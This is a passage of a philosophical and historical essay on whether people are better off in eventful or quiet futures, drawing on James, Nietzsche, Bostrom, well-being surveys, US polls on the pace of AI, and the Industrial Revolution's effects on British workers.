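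James praised toil but didn't think it was enough to make a life significant. Walter Wyckoff, a writer who had taken a job as an unskilled labourer, reported that he and his workmates felt no pride, only monotony and a longing for the signal to quit. James noted that the explorer Nansen got much dirtier on his polar expedition than these labourers did, and nobody thinks less of Nansen's life for it. He argued that the difference was Nansen's ideal. In his view, a significant life combines an ideal with the courage and effort to pursue it, and neither is enough alone. The ideal must also be new in some way to the person who holds it, though it may be routine to somebody else.

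This conclusion does not require upheaval. James said that people can combine an ideal with effort in any circumstances, and he suspected that even the visitors to Chautauqua had more inner struggle than he had noticed. But his standard still leans towards the spectator's view. He asked what makes a life significant for "publicly recognizable purposes" and set inner joy aside as private, though it matters a great deal from the resident's point of view.

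Someone who shares James's first reaction to Chautauqua should say which evil she would bring back. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that the present world without childhood leukaemia seems simply better, but that if you keep adding improvements, you eventually reach a world that no longer attracts you. He compared this to removing a wart and then having far too much plastic surgery. Either one of the later improvements did harm, or we are wrong to dislike the result. The last hardships may be ones people need, though James would hardly have wanted typhoid at Chautauqua, and what he missed there sounds more like a difficult task.

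James (1910) later tried to supply one in *The Moral Equivalent of War*, writing as a pacifist who thought that other pacifists misunderstood their opponents. He argued that telling people war is horrible is useless because "the horrors make the fascination". He asked his readers to imagine a vote on whether to erase the American Civil War from history and replace it with a peaceful transition to the same present. He thought that hardly anyone would agree, because Americans treasured the memory of the efforts made in that war, but that nobody would vote to start another civil war to gain a similar treasure.

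If upheaval were worth having for the courage it brings out, James's imaginary voters should be willing to consider a second civil war. Their refusal suggests that they value the first as an inheritance from others who have already done the suffering. Roughly 700,000 soldiers died in the Civil War, and the voters were their descendants and successors.

James still believed that the military virtues, such as courage, discipline and the surrender of private interest, were permanent human goods, and that a peace devoted to pleasure alone would not last. He therefore proposed to conscript young people for some years into an "army enlisted against Nature". They would wash dishes and work in mines and foundries, on December fishing fleets and on the frames of skyscrapers. He thought this would give them "toughness without callousness" and share hard labour more fairly, since some people did nothing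 else all their lives while others did none.

The proposal is compulsory, and James wrote it with young men in mind. It also depends on there being work that needs doing. A conscript on a trawler in December knows that people will eat what he catches. If machines could catch the fish more cheaply and safely, he would be there only to build his character. But as long as useful, difficult work remains, James's proposal shows that a peaceful society could ask a great deal of its members.

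### The last man and centuries of boredom

In the prologue to *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883), Friedrich Nietzsche made a far harsher complaint against comfort. His "last men" say they have invented happiness. They work because work is entertaining, but take care that it doesn't tire them. They don't want to be rich or poor, since both are too much trouble. Everybody wants the same things, and anyone who feels differently goes willingly to the madhouse. When the prophet Zarathustra describes this to a crowd as the most contemptible future he can imagine, they beg him to give it to them.

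The crowd's answer shows that Nietzsche thinks people can like their lives even when those lives are contemptible. He isn't predicting that the last men will suffer, so learning that they are satisfied would not trouble him. Someone who judges a life only by how it feels to the person living it will reject his claim. Others may agree that the last men lack something, just as a man would if he lived happily for decades but never loved anyone or wanted to understand anything.

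The last men lack longing and variety, but upheaval doesn't reliably produce either. A refugee who spends the day looking for bread and a safe bed has probably put her larger ambitions aside, and governments at war usually demand more conformity. A society could do more to encourage both longing and variety by protecting eccentrics and giving people demanding things to attempt.

A century later, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama applied Nietzsche's worry to his own time. In *The End of History?* (1989), he argued that liberal democracy no longer had a serious rival as an idea about how to organise society. Events would continue, but the great ideological contest was over. In a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Does Democratic Wave Signal History's End?*, he expected "a very sad time" in which economic calculation, technical problem-solving and consumer demand would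 replace the daring and idealism of the old struggle. He ended by suggesting that the prospect of "centuries of boredom" might restart history.

Charles Powell, who recommended the essay to Margaret Thatcher in September 1989, thought that Fukuyama had added the boredom "rather facetiously" and that his argument didn't need it. Fukuyama took it more seriously in his 1992 book, *The End of History and the Last Man*, where he argued that people who grow up after a just cause has won may fight against that cause because they want something to fight for. Someone who thinks upheaval is purely bad could accept this, since it is a claim about whether calm can last. It would give her a practical reason to provide restless people with an outlet. Fukuyama mentioned business, politics, science and mountaineering.

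His list of dull replacements is also questionable. Many engineers and doctors find the "endless solving of technical problems" absorbing, and the work takes imagination. The ideological struggle looks daring and idealistic partly because most of the people sent to labour camps during it did not write its history.

Bertrand Russell agreed that boredom is dangerous. In *The Conquest of Happiness* (1930), he wrote that wars, pogroms and persecutions have all been partly a flight from it. He considered excitement, rather than pleasure, to be the opposite of boredom, since running away from someone who is trying to kill you is unpleasant but not boring. But he drew the opposite lesson about excitement, arguing that people get used to it as they do to a drug, so they need more and more and lose their taste for ordinary pleasures. He thought that children should learn to bear some monotony, because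 nobody can finish a long and difficult piece of work without enduring some.

Russell distinguished fruitful boredom, which comes from going without constant stimulation, from stultifying boredom, which comes from having nothing worthwhile to do. This distinction weakens Fukuyama's prediction, because a quiet century need not produce the stultifying kind unless it leaves people idle.

Russell also pointed out that great men have mostly led quiet lives. Darwin sailed round the world and then stayed at home, and Marx spent much of his later life in the British Museum. Russell exaggerated when he said that Kant never went more than ten miles from Königsberg, since Kant had worked as a tutor farther away. But Kant, though he advocated discord, did keep famously regular hours. These lives show that a person can do important work without personal upheaval, but not how the same men would have fared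 in a quiet world, because all three lived through or soon after wars and revolutions in Europe. Whether turmoil breeds great art and thought is a question for historians.

### Muzak, potatoes and Galactic Westeros

The same disagreement arises about whole civilisations. Derek Parfit noticed that if only total well-being counts, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of very happy people. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion, so slightly more than a trillion people with a well-being of 1 each would have a higher total. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and later pictured the larger population living on "muzak and potatoes".

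One online essayist thinks Parfit's world seems repugnant mostly because it is dull. To separate dullness from low well-being, he imagines a "Galactic Westeros", named after the setting of *Game of Thrones*. Trillions of people live there among great houses, betrayals, wars and beautiful art, and many of them are slaves or otherwise miserable. On average, their lives are barely worth living, as in Parfit's world. He also imagines a hundred thousand monks in permanent bliss, to whom nothing ever happens. He expects most people would rather Westeros existed than the monks, though they might not choose to live there.

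Dullness probably explains some of the reaction to Parfit's example. But Parfit had already noted in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a life might be barely worth living either because it is painless but drab, or because its ecstasies only just make up for its agonies. It is far from obvious that a trillion lives of the second kind would be easier to accept.

The average also hides how differently people fare. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in Westeros have a well-being of 30, while the other 60 are at −19, which means that their lives are worse than no life at all. The average is

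(40 × 30 − 60 × 19) / 100 = 0.6

In a muzak world with the same average, everyone has a well-being of 0.6 and nobody's life is worse than nothing. Someone assigned a life at random would have a 60% chance of a terrible one in Westeros and no chance of one in the muzak world.

The essayist could answer that these figures leave out how interesting Westeros is. But if its people enjoy living interesting lives, that enjoyment is already part of their well-being, and adding it again would count it twice. If nobody in Westeros enjoys it, the interest has to be valuable apart from anyone's life. Some philosophers believe that beauty or complexity has this kind of value, but they would still have to explain why it should outweigh the suffering of 60 in every 100 people, and it is hard to see who could ask those people to accept that explanation. People who say they would rather Westeros existed but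 wouldn't live there seem to be making the spectator's error.

Interest can outweigh suffering within one life. Climbers and marathon runners put up with a lot of pain because the experience absorbs them. The people who suffer are also the ones who benefit, and they chose the experience and can usually stop. An upheaval generally meets none of these conditions. In Westeros, the lords enjoy the intrigue while their armies burn the villages. Kant noticed a similar unfairness across time, and found it strange that earlier generations should labour on a building that only the last will get to live in.

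The essayist concedes much of this. He calls interestingness a luxury good, since a prisoner under torture only wants to get out, and he recalls finding *Brave New World* rather pleasant when he read it at an unhappy time. He distinguishes suffering that adds something to a life, such as the strain of difficult work, from suffering that adds nothing. Yet he suggests that even the pointless kind might be necessary, because without it we couldn't recognise the meaningful kind, and because it gives people something to fight heroically.

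People can understand an evil that no longer exists. Smallpox has been gone since the late 1970s, but we still know what it was and admire the people who worked to eradicate it for ending the disease. Nobody proposes to release the virus again so that another generation of doctors can have the same noble task.

### When nothing urgent is left

The worry about quiet futures is most serious in Bostrom's solved world, where hardly any practical problems like smallpox are left. The replies to Kant and Nietzsche relied on remedies such as hard work and useful service, which would be much harder to find there.

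Part of the worry is that people might run out of things that deserve their interest. Boredom would be a smaller problem, because people who can reshape their own minds could stop feeling it. There would be plenty of new books, since someone who read one every week for a thousand years would finish 52,000, far fewer than publishers now bring out in a single year. But after the first ten thousand, she might find few new *kinds* of book.

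Ordinary life already includes a decline of this sort. In her first year or two, a child finds out that objects still exist when she can't see them and that other people have their own wishes. No adult makes discoveries this large in a year, yet adults don't generally conclude that their lives have stopped being worthwhile. James's view that an ideal only has to be new to the person who holds it also helps, since every new child could find old music fresh. It helps much less if the same people live for a million years. They might need long projects or deep attachments to sustain them once novelty is rare. Upheaval would be a poor substitute, because anyone who lived long enough would eventually find wars repetitive too.

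The other part of the worry is that people would lack purpose. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that practical necessities work like an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. Without rent to pay or people who need our help, we might become contented "pleasure blobs". His first answer is that people can invent purposes. A golfer sets herself the goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes without carrying it there by hand. People in a solved world could likewise set themselves goals that rule out asking a machine for help.

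This may seem like make-believe compared with feeding a hungry family, and Bostrom grants that some people will want purposes they didn't make up. He thinks other people can provide them. If a friend wants you in particular to do something, and you care about what she wants, no machine can do it for you. He admits that this bare two-person version is a bit "hokey", and his host gives a better example. If a couple ask you to speak at their wedding, and a machine writes an excellent speech with no effort from you, they may reasonably feel let down. Traditions are similar, since a community that builds robots to perform its rituals hasn't kept them up.

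Bostrom also believes there are many "quiet values" that we hardly notice at present, such as honouring ancestors, keeping up traditions and giving a beautiful shape to one's life and relationships. He compares them to stars, which are in the sky all day but hidden by the brighter sun. At the moment, pain, injustice and the need to earn a living rightly take up most of our attention. Once people had dealt with these, they could see the quieter reasons for action and would be right to give them more weight. If he is right, each new upheaval has a drawback that its admirers overlook, because it brings back urgent needs that hide these values again.

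A sceptic can reply that once urgent needs are gone, the shape of one's friendships might become the most important thing left to attend to without becoming very important. Bostrom can answer that such quiet values seem minor because urgent needs have always obscured them. Neither side can settle the matter now, and Bostrom himself says only that he thinks such values might exist. People who already live free of pressing needs offer mixed evidence. Some take up music or devote themselves to their grandchildren. But Bostrom also observes that boredom, lethargy and lack of purpose already make people miserable when they have things too easy, so removing urgent needs is evidently not always enough to make people notice the quiet values.

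## Which kind of life do people choose when asked?

Kant and James relied largely on their own sense of what other people's lives would lack. Psychologists have since asked people in dozens of countries what kind of life they want, and most choose happiness over a life full of surprises. Pollsters have asked Americans how fast AI should develop, and most think it is moving too fast. But hardly any of these questions mention upheaval, so applying the answers to quiet and eventful futures takes some care.

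### Happy, meaningful or rich

Psychologists usually describe a good life as a happy one, with pleasure and contentment, or a meaningful one, with purpose and service to others. In *A psychologically rich life* (2021), Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate argue for a third kind, the "psychologically rich" life, which is full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees things. Such a life needn't be pleasant or useful to anybody. Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life* gives the example of Goldmund, a penniless wanderer in a novel by Hermann Hesse.

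In 2020 Oishi and his colleagues asked people in Angola, Germany, India, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Singapore, South Korea and the United States to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich one. Depending on the country, between 49.7% and 69.9% chose the happy life and between 14.2% and 38.5% the meaningful one. The share choosing the psychologically rich life ranged from 6.7% in Singapore to 16.8% in Germany. According to Quartz, it was no more popular in Western or wealthier countries than elsewhere.

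These figures depend on how the researchers described each life. The happy life was also "stable, simple and comfortable", while the rich one was "eventful, interesting, dramatic and surprising". People couldn't choose happiness without simplicity, or interest without drama, so we can't tell how many chose the happy life for its stability.

In *Individuals' Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, Dahlen and Thorbjørnsen (2022) used the same adjectives but asked 707 Swedes to rate separately, from 1 to 10, how important each kind of life was to them. The eventful, dramatic life scored 6.46, the meaningful one 7.36 and the happy, stable one 7.68. Economic security, good health and access to what one needs scored highest, at 8.24. Ratings for the happy and eventful lives had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05), so respondents who cared a lot about stability were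 about as keen on an eventful life as the others. The sample may not be typical, because the researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements. Still, the result suggests that making people choose exaggerates the conflict, since many want both security and some variety.

Oishi's team also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 South Koreans what they most regretted, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said richer. Fewer Koreans (27.6%) said happier. The shares who said richer are far higher than the share who chose a rich life when asked directly, and Scientific American treats them as an indirect measure of how many people want one.

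Another possible explanation is that many people found the question hard and guessed. If everyone had picked one of the three answers at random, each would have received about 33%, and Oishi sums up the results in The Psychologist (2025) as roughly a third each. The samples are large enough, though, to show that the answers weren't all random. The regrets also tended to be about missed chances, such as one person's regret about not going to a four-year college and missing "some interesting experiences" there. A peaceful country offers more chances of that kind than a country at war.

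Todd Kashdan, who has spent his career studying curiosity, wanted the idea of psychological richness to be right, but in *Psychological Richness* he doubts that the evidence is good enough. When Oishi's team asked people to describe their ideal lives, they used words such as family, work, money, stability and peace. Richness mostly appeared when researchers gave people a checklist that included it. Kashdan also relies on a draft critique, not yet peer reviewed, which reanalysed the original questionnaire and found that it measured four or five loosely related qualities instead of one. In an early version of the questionnaire, an item about having had many difficult experiences barely correlated with the others. If that result holds up, lives full of novelty are not especially likely to be full of hardship.

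### A term abroad and a hurricane

A psychologically rich life can, by definition, include upheaval. In University of Florida's *Psychologists introduce third path to a 'good life'*, Westgate gives living through a hurricane as an example of an experience that can be rich without being happy. Kashdan quotes critics who think this makes the idea absurd, because starvation or a war zone would then be good for people as long as it changed their outlook. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) found that grief was one of the emotions that best characterised rich lives in samples of 158 and 435 people. Thrill and compassion were also among these emotions in the larger sample.

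Nobody asked the Germans who chose a rich life whether they would want a war. The best evidence about what makes lives richer comes from studying abroad, which is much milder. Young (2021), in *We've neglected the role of "psychological richness"*, reports that students who studied abroad ended up with higher richness scores than those who stayed on campus, although the two groups had started about equal. Their happiness and sense of meaning didn't change. Unlike people who lose their homes in a hurricane, exchange students choose to go, know when the term ends and usually have a home to return to. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* lists curiosity, time, energy and spontaneity as things that make a rich life easier to lead, and a family that has just lost its house has little time or energy to spare.

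One finding does link a taste for novelty to support for social change. Young reports that people with richer lives favoured such change more, while people with happy or meaningful lives tended to prefer the existing order. So some people who like variety in their own lives may also welcome it in public life. But most changes that people campaign for, such as a new marriage law or a higher minimum wage, can come through an ordinary vote, so people can support them without wanting upheaval.

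### How much of a good thing people want

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues tested whether people would choose a perfectly untroubled life if nothing stood in the way. They asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then 5,650 people in 27, to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. For happiness, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever".

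On average, people asked for 70 to 80% of the maximum. In the first study, more than a third wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted perfect happiness. People in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan asked for somewhat less than people elsewhere, averaging 74 compared with 80. The researchers had predicted this because Buddhism, Taoism and similar traditions treat good and bad as connected and always changing. The difference was modest, and it did not reliably appear when people were asked what they wanted for their country on matters such as morality, crime and technological advance.

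The researchers also asked, "If you could choose how long you lived, how long would that be?" The median answer was 90 years if people aged normally. When participants in the first study imagined a pill that gave eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, and 29.3% wanted to live forever.

Hardly anyone wanted uninterrupted happiness, but ordinary disappointments and losses would supply all the sadness that most participants asked for. A person who chooses 75, for example, may simply want to be able to mourn her parents. James might have taken these answers as support for his complaint about Chautauqua, but they give no reason to add a war or an economic depression.

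The answers about lifespan also changed a lot from one study to the next. With the pill, the median in China fell from about 200 years in the first study to 120 in the second, while in Peru it rose from 150 to 500. The two studies surveyed different people, about 180 to 290 in each of these countries, but swings of that size suggest that many people have no settled view. They have never had to choose, and someone who asked for 120 years might well change their mind if they were still healthy at 119.

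### Is AI moving too fast?

Polls about AI are more relevant to upheaval, because AI will change people's lives whether they choose it or not. In a YouGov (2026) poll of Americans, taken for *The Economist* from 29 May to 1 June, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, 22% said the pace was about right, and 1% said it was too slow. Most Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) said it was too fast. Adults under 45 were somewhat more likely than older people to say the pace was about right (28% against 18%).

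In an earlier YouGov poll for *The Economist*, 71% of Americans said AI was progressing too fast (Çelebi, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*, 19 May 2026). In the same poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. In that respect, AI's arrival has not been orderly for about half of Americans.

The size of the majority favoring caution on AI depends on how the question is worded. In a January 2026 Fox News poll that offered three answers, 59% of voters said AI was moving too quickly, 33% said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A Fox poll the month before offered only two answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and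 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

Suppose that opinion didn't change between the two polls, that everyone who found AI too fast chose careful development, and that everyone who found it too slow chose rapid development. Then the 80% who chose careful development must include the 59% who found AI too fast and about 21 percentage points from the 33% who were content with the pace. Those who were content weren't asking for a slowdown, so we can't read the 80% as the share who want slower AI.

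A poll from May 2025 also offered only two answers. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to go fast, even if that led to mistakes. Few people favour mistakes, and someone who doubts that going slowly would prevent them had no suitable answer. The question mentioned delayed breakthroughs only in general terms, and people might answer differently if the delayed breakthrough were a treatment for their own illness.

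Status quo bias doesn't easily explain these results. If people liked whatever pace they were used to, "about right" should have been the most popular answer, but only 22% of respondents chose it in the YouGov poll and 33% in the Fox poll. Most respondents also pass the reversal test, since they think a different pace would be better. They might still be biased towards the world as it was before AI, because anyone who wants to keep that world will think AI is moving too fast at almost any speed.

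Opinions about AI also shift from year to year. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become less favorable after two years of improving, with the largest shift among young adults. All of these polls come from the United States, but AI developed there will also affect people in many other countries.

### Choosing for other people

People who answer a survey don't have to act on their answers. Respondents could choose the rich life without leaving a steady job, or tell YouGov that AI was moving too fast and keep using it. Economists often prefer to study how people spend their own money and time. That works for holidays and careers, but nobody can buy a slower pace of change for a whole society, so surveys and votes are the main evidence available.

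People also get used to what they have, as the students did with their mugs and chocolate bars, so someone who dreads a changed world may be content in it after ten years. Present preferences are therefore a poor guide to how much people would like a settled future that none of them has seen. They are a better guide to the transition, because the people answering would go through it themselves, with the trades, debts and houses they have now.

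People's preferences about their own lives deserve a lot of weight when the choice affects only them, but much less when it would settle how everybody lives. In a town of 100, 15 people might want a psychologically rich life and the other 85 a happy or meaningful one. In an orderly society, the 15 can travel, change careers and meet unusual people while the 85 stay at home. An upheaval would bring surprises to everyone, including the 85 who don't want them, and it might close the borders and stop the 15 from traveling. But an orderly society that assigned everyone a job for life would fail the 15 as badly as a war would fail the rest, so this is a good argument for order only if people remain free to choose an eventful life.

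The 65% who think AI is moving too fast have a different kind of claim, because other people are changing their lives without asking them. A patient's refusal counts even when the doctor knows better, and similarly the public's objection counts even if some people are wrong about what would be good for them. But a patient decides only about her own body, whereas Americans who slowed AI down would also affect a sick person in Lagos who might have gained from faster medical research. On the impersonal view, they would also be deciding for later generations, who can't be asked. A majority can fairly demand that companies and governments justify the pace they have chosen, but whether a slower pace would be better depends on what rapid change does to people.

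## How did the Industrial Revolution affect those who lived through it?

People who expect a transformative technology usually compare it with Britain's Industrial Revolution. The period from about 1770 to 1870 covers the famous inventions and the first decades in which most workers clearly gained from them. The change was slow on average, since output per worker never grew much faster than 1% a year, but some trades collapsed and some towns doubled in size within a generation. Historians have no surveys of life satisfaction from the period, so they rely on records of wages, heights and deaths, and on several hundred autobiographies by working people.

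### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, whose family part-owned a cotton mill near Manchester, wrote that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was largely right about the preceding decades. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. The rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the middle of the nineteenth. Between 1840 and 1900, however, the real wage rose by 123%, faster than output per worker, which rose by 90%.

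Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. An invention that lets one person do the work of two affects an economy much as doubling the workforce would, because there is twice as much labour for each mill and machine. Employers could not easily make do with less capital. Allen estimates that in 1810 the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was about 0.2, which means that if the cost of capital rose by 10% relative to wages, employers would use only about 2% less capital per worker. Owners of scarce mills, machines and houses could therefore earn high profits.

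Those profits eventually ended the shortage of capital. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new investment had to come from landlords and from capitalists, who saved roughly a fifth of their profits. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the mid-nineteenth century the country had enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

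Allen also ran his model without some of the historical changes. Without the rise in productivity, the economy did not grow and inequality did not change. With the rise in productivity but no population growth, wages rose almost as fast as output and the pause in wage growth disappeared, because Britain did not have to equip and house a growing population. But the population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth alone can't have caused the pause.

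Allen's 12% comes from Charles Feinstein's work. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, and found that a typical working-class family was less than 15% better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s. Gregory Clark's figures show a much larger gain, with real wages up 46.5% between 1780 and 1840. Part of the difference may be that Feinstein covered manual workers in general, while Clark (2005), in *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, relied on building workers.

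According to Allen, though, the main difference is in the price index. If money earnings rise by 40%, for example, the real gain is 12% if prices rise by 25%, but 46% if prices fall by 4%. Allen's *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) combined the best components of Clark's and Feinstein's price indices, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. He adds that wage growth pauses even in Clark's series, though less markedly.

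Most wage series are calculated from daily pay, but nobody knows how many days a year labourers worked. In *Unreal Wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf instead used payments to people hired by the year, and their series rises by 35% between 1780 and 1840. That is a reason to treat Feinstein's figure as the low end of the plausible range. If people were also working more days, as some historians believe, part of any gain in yearly income came from giving up rest.

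The most damaging criticism of Allen comes from Crafts (2020), who accepts his wage figures but questions what he compares them with. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts calculates that output per worker rose by 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and notes that Allen's preferred wage index rose by 18%, not 12%. Crafts also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44%. Profits did take a larger share, but mostly at the expense of landlords.

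Workers could keep their share of income and still gain little, because the goods they made got cheaper relative to the goods they bought. Suppose a mill pays a worker 10 shillings a week and sells cloth at a shilling a yard. If the price of cloth halves, the mill must sell 20 yards instead of 10 to pay the same wage, so the wage has doubled measured in cloth. But if bread and rent cost as much as before, the worker is hardly better off. Much of the benefit of cheap cotton went to foreigners who bought British cloth.

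Crafts estimates that the typical worker's real earnings rose only 11.6% between 1770 and 1820, or about 0.2% a year, which is too little for anyone to notice. He still thinks this was a good result, because the population was growing at more than 1% a year, and in earlier centuries growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Ireland's population also grew quickly, but it had much less industry to employ people, and about a million died there in the famine of the 1840s. Ireland differed from Britain in many other ways, so it is only a rough guide to what would have happened in Britain without industrialization.

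### Shorter men and shorter lives

In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used military recruits' records to estimate the heights of British men. Heights rose for men born up to about the 1820s, then fell by roughly two centimetres for those born towards the middle of the century. If the figures are right, children were worse nourished or ill more often in the decades when wages began to recover.

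The height figures may be wrong, because the British army relied on volunteers, and better civilian pay could have kept taller men from enlisting. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz raised this objection in 2017, after finding that heights fall during industrialisation mainly in self-selected samples. Ariell Zimran corrected American records for this kind of selection and still found a decline. The British decline is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

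Mortality data are better evidence here because they aren't limited to people who enlisted. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy at birth in Britain's large provincial towns was about 35 in the 1820s, 29 in the 1830s, 30 in the 1840s and 34 in the 1850s. It did not rise clearly above its 1820s level until the 1870s. The average for England and Wales stayed at around 40 or 41 for most of this time. In the early 1840s, life expectancy was about 25 in Manchester and 45 in rural Surrey. Most of that gap came from the deaths of small children.

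The flat national figure for life expectancy may mean that conditions were improving in some places while more families moved to the worst ones. For example, if life expectancy were 44 in the country and 30 in the large towns, and the towns' share of births rose from 10% to 25%, the average would fall from 42.6 to 40.5, even though neither place had become less healthy. Families usually moved to the towns for the wages, and some knew the risk, but their children had no say in the decision.

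Historians disagree about how much the towns themselves contributed to the high death rates of the 1830s and 1840s. Romola Davenport (2020) compared British towns with rural districts and foreign cities, and found that deaths among children aged one to four rose in many kinds of place from about 1830, not only in industrial towns. The timing matches a more virulent form of scarlet fever, which would have spread even without industrialization. She argues that the crisis was milder and more widespread than Szreter and Mooney thought. But even in better decades, children born in large towns could expect to live several years less than those born in the country.

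### The handloom weavers

The new spinning machines at first helped weavers, who prospered from about 1780 to 1800. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, describe how the labour needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton fell from more than 50,000 hours in the early eighteenth century to 2,000 in 1780 and 300 by about 1795. The mills produced so much cheap yarn that more weavers were needed. Weaving was easy to learn, needed little equipment, and let a family work at home. Thousands of people took it up, including many spinners who had lost their work to the machines.

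Weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Age of Revolution* (1962), puts a Bolton weaver's weekly money wage at 33 shillings in 1795, 14 in 1815 and 5.5 in the early 1830s, when prices were similar to those of 1795.

The first part of the fall more likely happened because anyone could enter the trade. Discharged soldiers, Irish migrants and weavers' own children kept crowding in after demand had stopped growing fast enough to employ them, and war repeatedly closed foreign markets. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, but there were too few power looms to explain the early collapse. Britain had only about 2,400 in 1813 and 14,000 in 1820. Even if each of the 14,000 did the work of three people, they would have replaced some 42,000 hand weavers, at a time when there were about 240,000. The number of hand weavers was still growing. The statistician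 George Henry Wood put it at 184,000 in 1806, and it did not fall much until after 1830.

Power looms then replaced nearly all the hand weavers. There were 100,000 power looms by 1833, and on Wood's figures the number of hand weavers fell to 123,000 in 1840, 43,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. Death and retirement can't have removed people that quickly, so most of them, or at least most of the younger ones, must have found other work. They had waited a long time for it because, as an article in Diplomatic Courier explains, the power looms needed few workers and Britain created too few other well-paid jobs until railway building took off in the 1830s.

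Handloom weaving declined over more than fifty years, from the first fall in wages to the last few thousand weavers. This slow pace didn't protect the weavers, because their pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. A man who was 20 in 1806 spent most of his working life in a trade that still existed. Karl Polanyi later argued that the rate of such changes matters as much as their direction, but a slower spread of the power loom would have helped the weavers only if fewer people had gone into weaving.

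Hardly anyone foresaw the collapse in weavers' living standards. When spinning machines displaced people in the 1770s and 1780s, weaving absorbed them, and many economists concluded that every new machine would be equally painless. David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* saying he had changed his mind. MIT's Stone Center (2026) says he did so because he had seen what happened to the weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson themselves say only that this is likely, because nobody has found when he was persuaded.

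### Why people broke machines

Workers who smashed machines seldom opposed all machinery. In 1779 crowds in Lancashire destroyed large spinning machines but reportedly spared the small jennies that people could use at home. The spinners told Parliament that "the Jennyes are in the Hands of the Poor" and that the patent machines were mostly in the hands of the rich. They objected to losing control of their work as well as their income.

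The Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, had different grievances. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, attacked shearing frames that were about to replace them. In Nottinghamshire knitters broke stocking frames, a type of machine more than two hundred years old, to protest against employers who cut piece rates, sold shoddy goods and hired people who had not served an apprenticeship. Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". The workers had few other ways to bargain, because the law banned unions and, as Acemoglu and Johnson note, fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832.

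War and hunger helped determine when workers broke textile frames. By 1812, trade restrictions had closed the American market, and wheat cost more than twice as much as it had twenty years earlier. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime and sent some 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties.

So many causes acted at once that it is hard to tell how much machines contributed. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) measures this for the Swing riots, in which farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned ricks and broke threshing machines in 1830 and after. Threshing by hand had given labourers much of their winter work, and a machine could take most of it away.

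Caprettini and Voth identified parishes that had adopted threshing machines by searching newspapers for farm sales that listed one. Riots were about twice as likely in those parishes. But a parish could have had both machines and riots because its farmers were unusually harsh, so they used soil as a natural experiment. The machines were most useful for wheat, which grows well on heavy soils, and how farmers treated their labourers did not determine the soil in their parish. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots. Unless heavy soil also led to riots in some other way, such as by making labourers depend more on a single crop, the machines were an important cause of the riots.

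They also found that riots were less common where labourers could get other work nearby, so the same machine could do much more harm in one parish than in another. The courts hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Yet many farmers gave up their threshing machines for years afterwards, and Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the labourers the most successful machine-breakers of the century.

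### What working people wrote

Emma Griffin read about 350 autobiographies by working people for *Liberty's Dawn* (2013), and many of the writers were pleased with how things had changed. Before industry came, they or their parents had often been short of work for months at a time and had depended on the goodwill of a master or a parish. In the growing towns, a man could usually find a job, change employers if he disliked his own, and marry younger. He might also learn to read properly at night school, preach in a chapel, or help run a union or a political club. Such men valued their independence, which wage indexes don't measure.

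The writers were not typical. They had survived, unlike the children who died in Manchester before they were five, and they had learned to write and thought their lives worth recording. People who had done all that were likely to tell a story of improvement. Only a small minority were women, and Griffin accepts that women gained much less than men, because most had few well-paid jobs to choose from and a household to look after.

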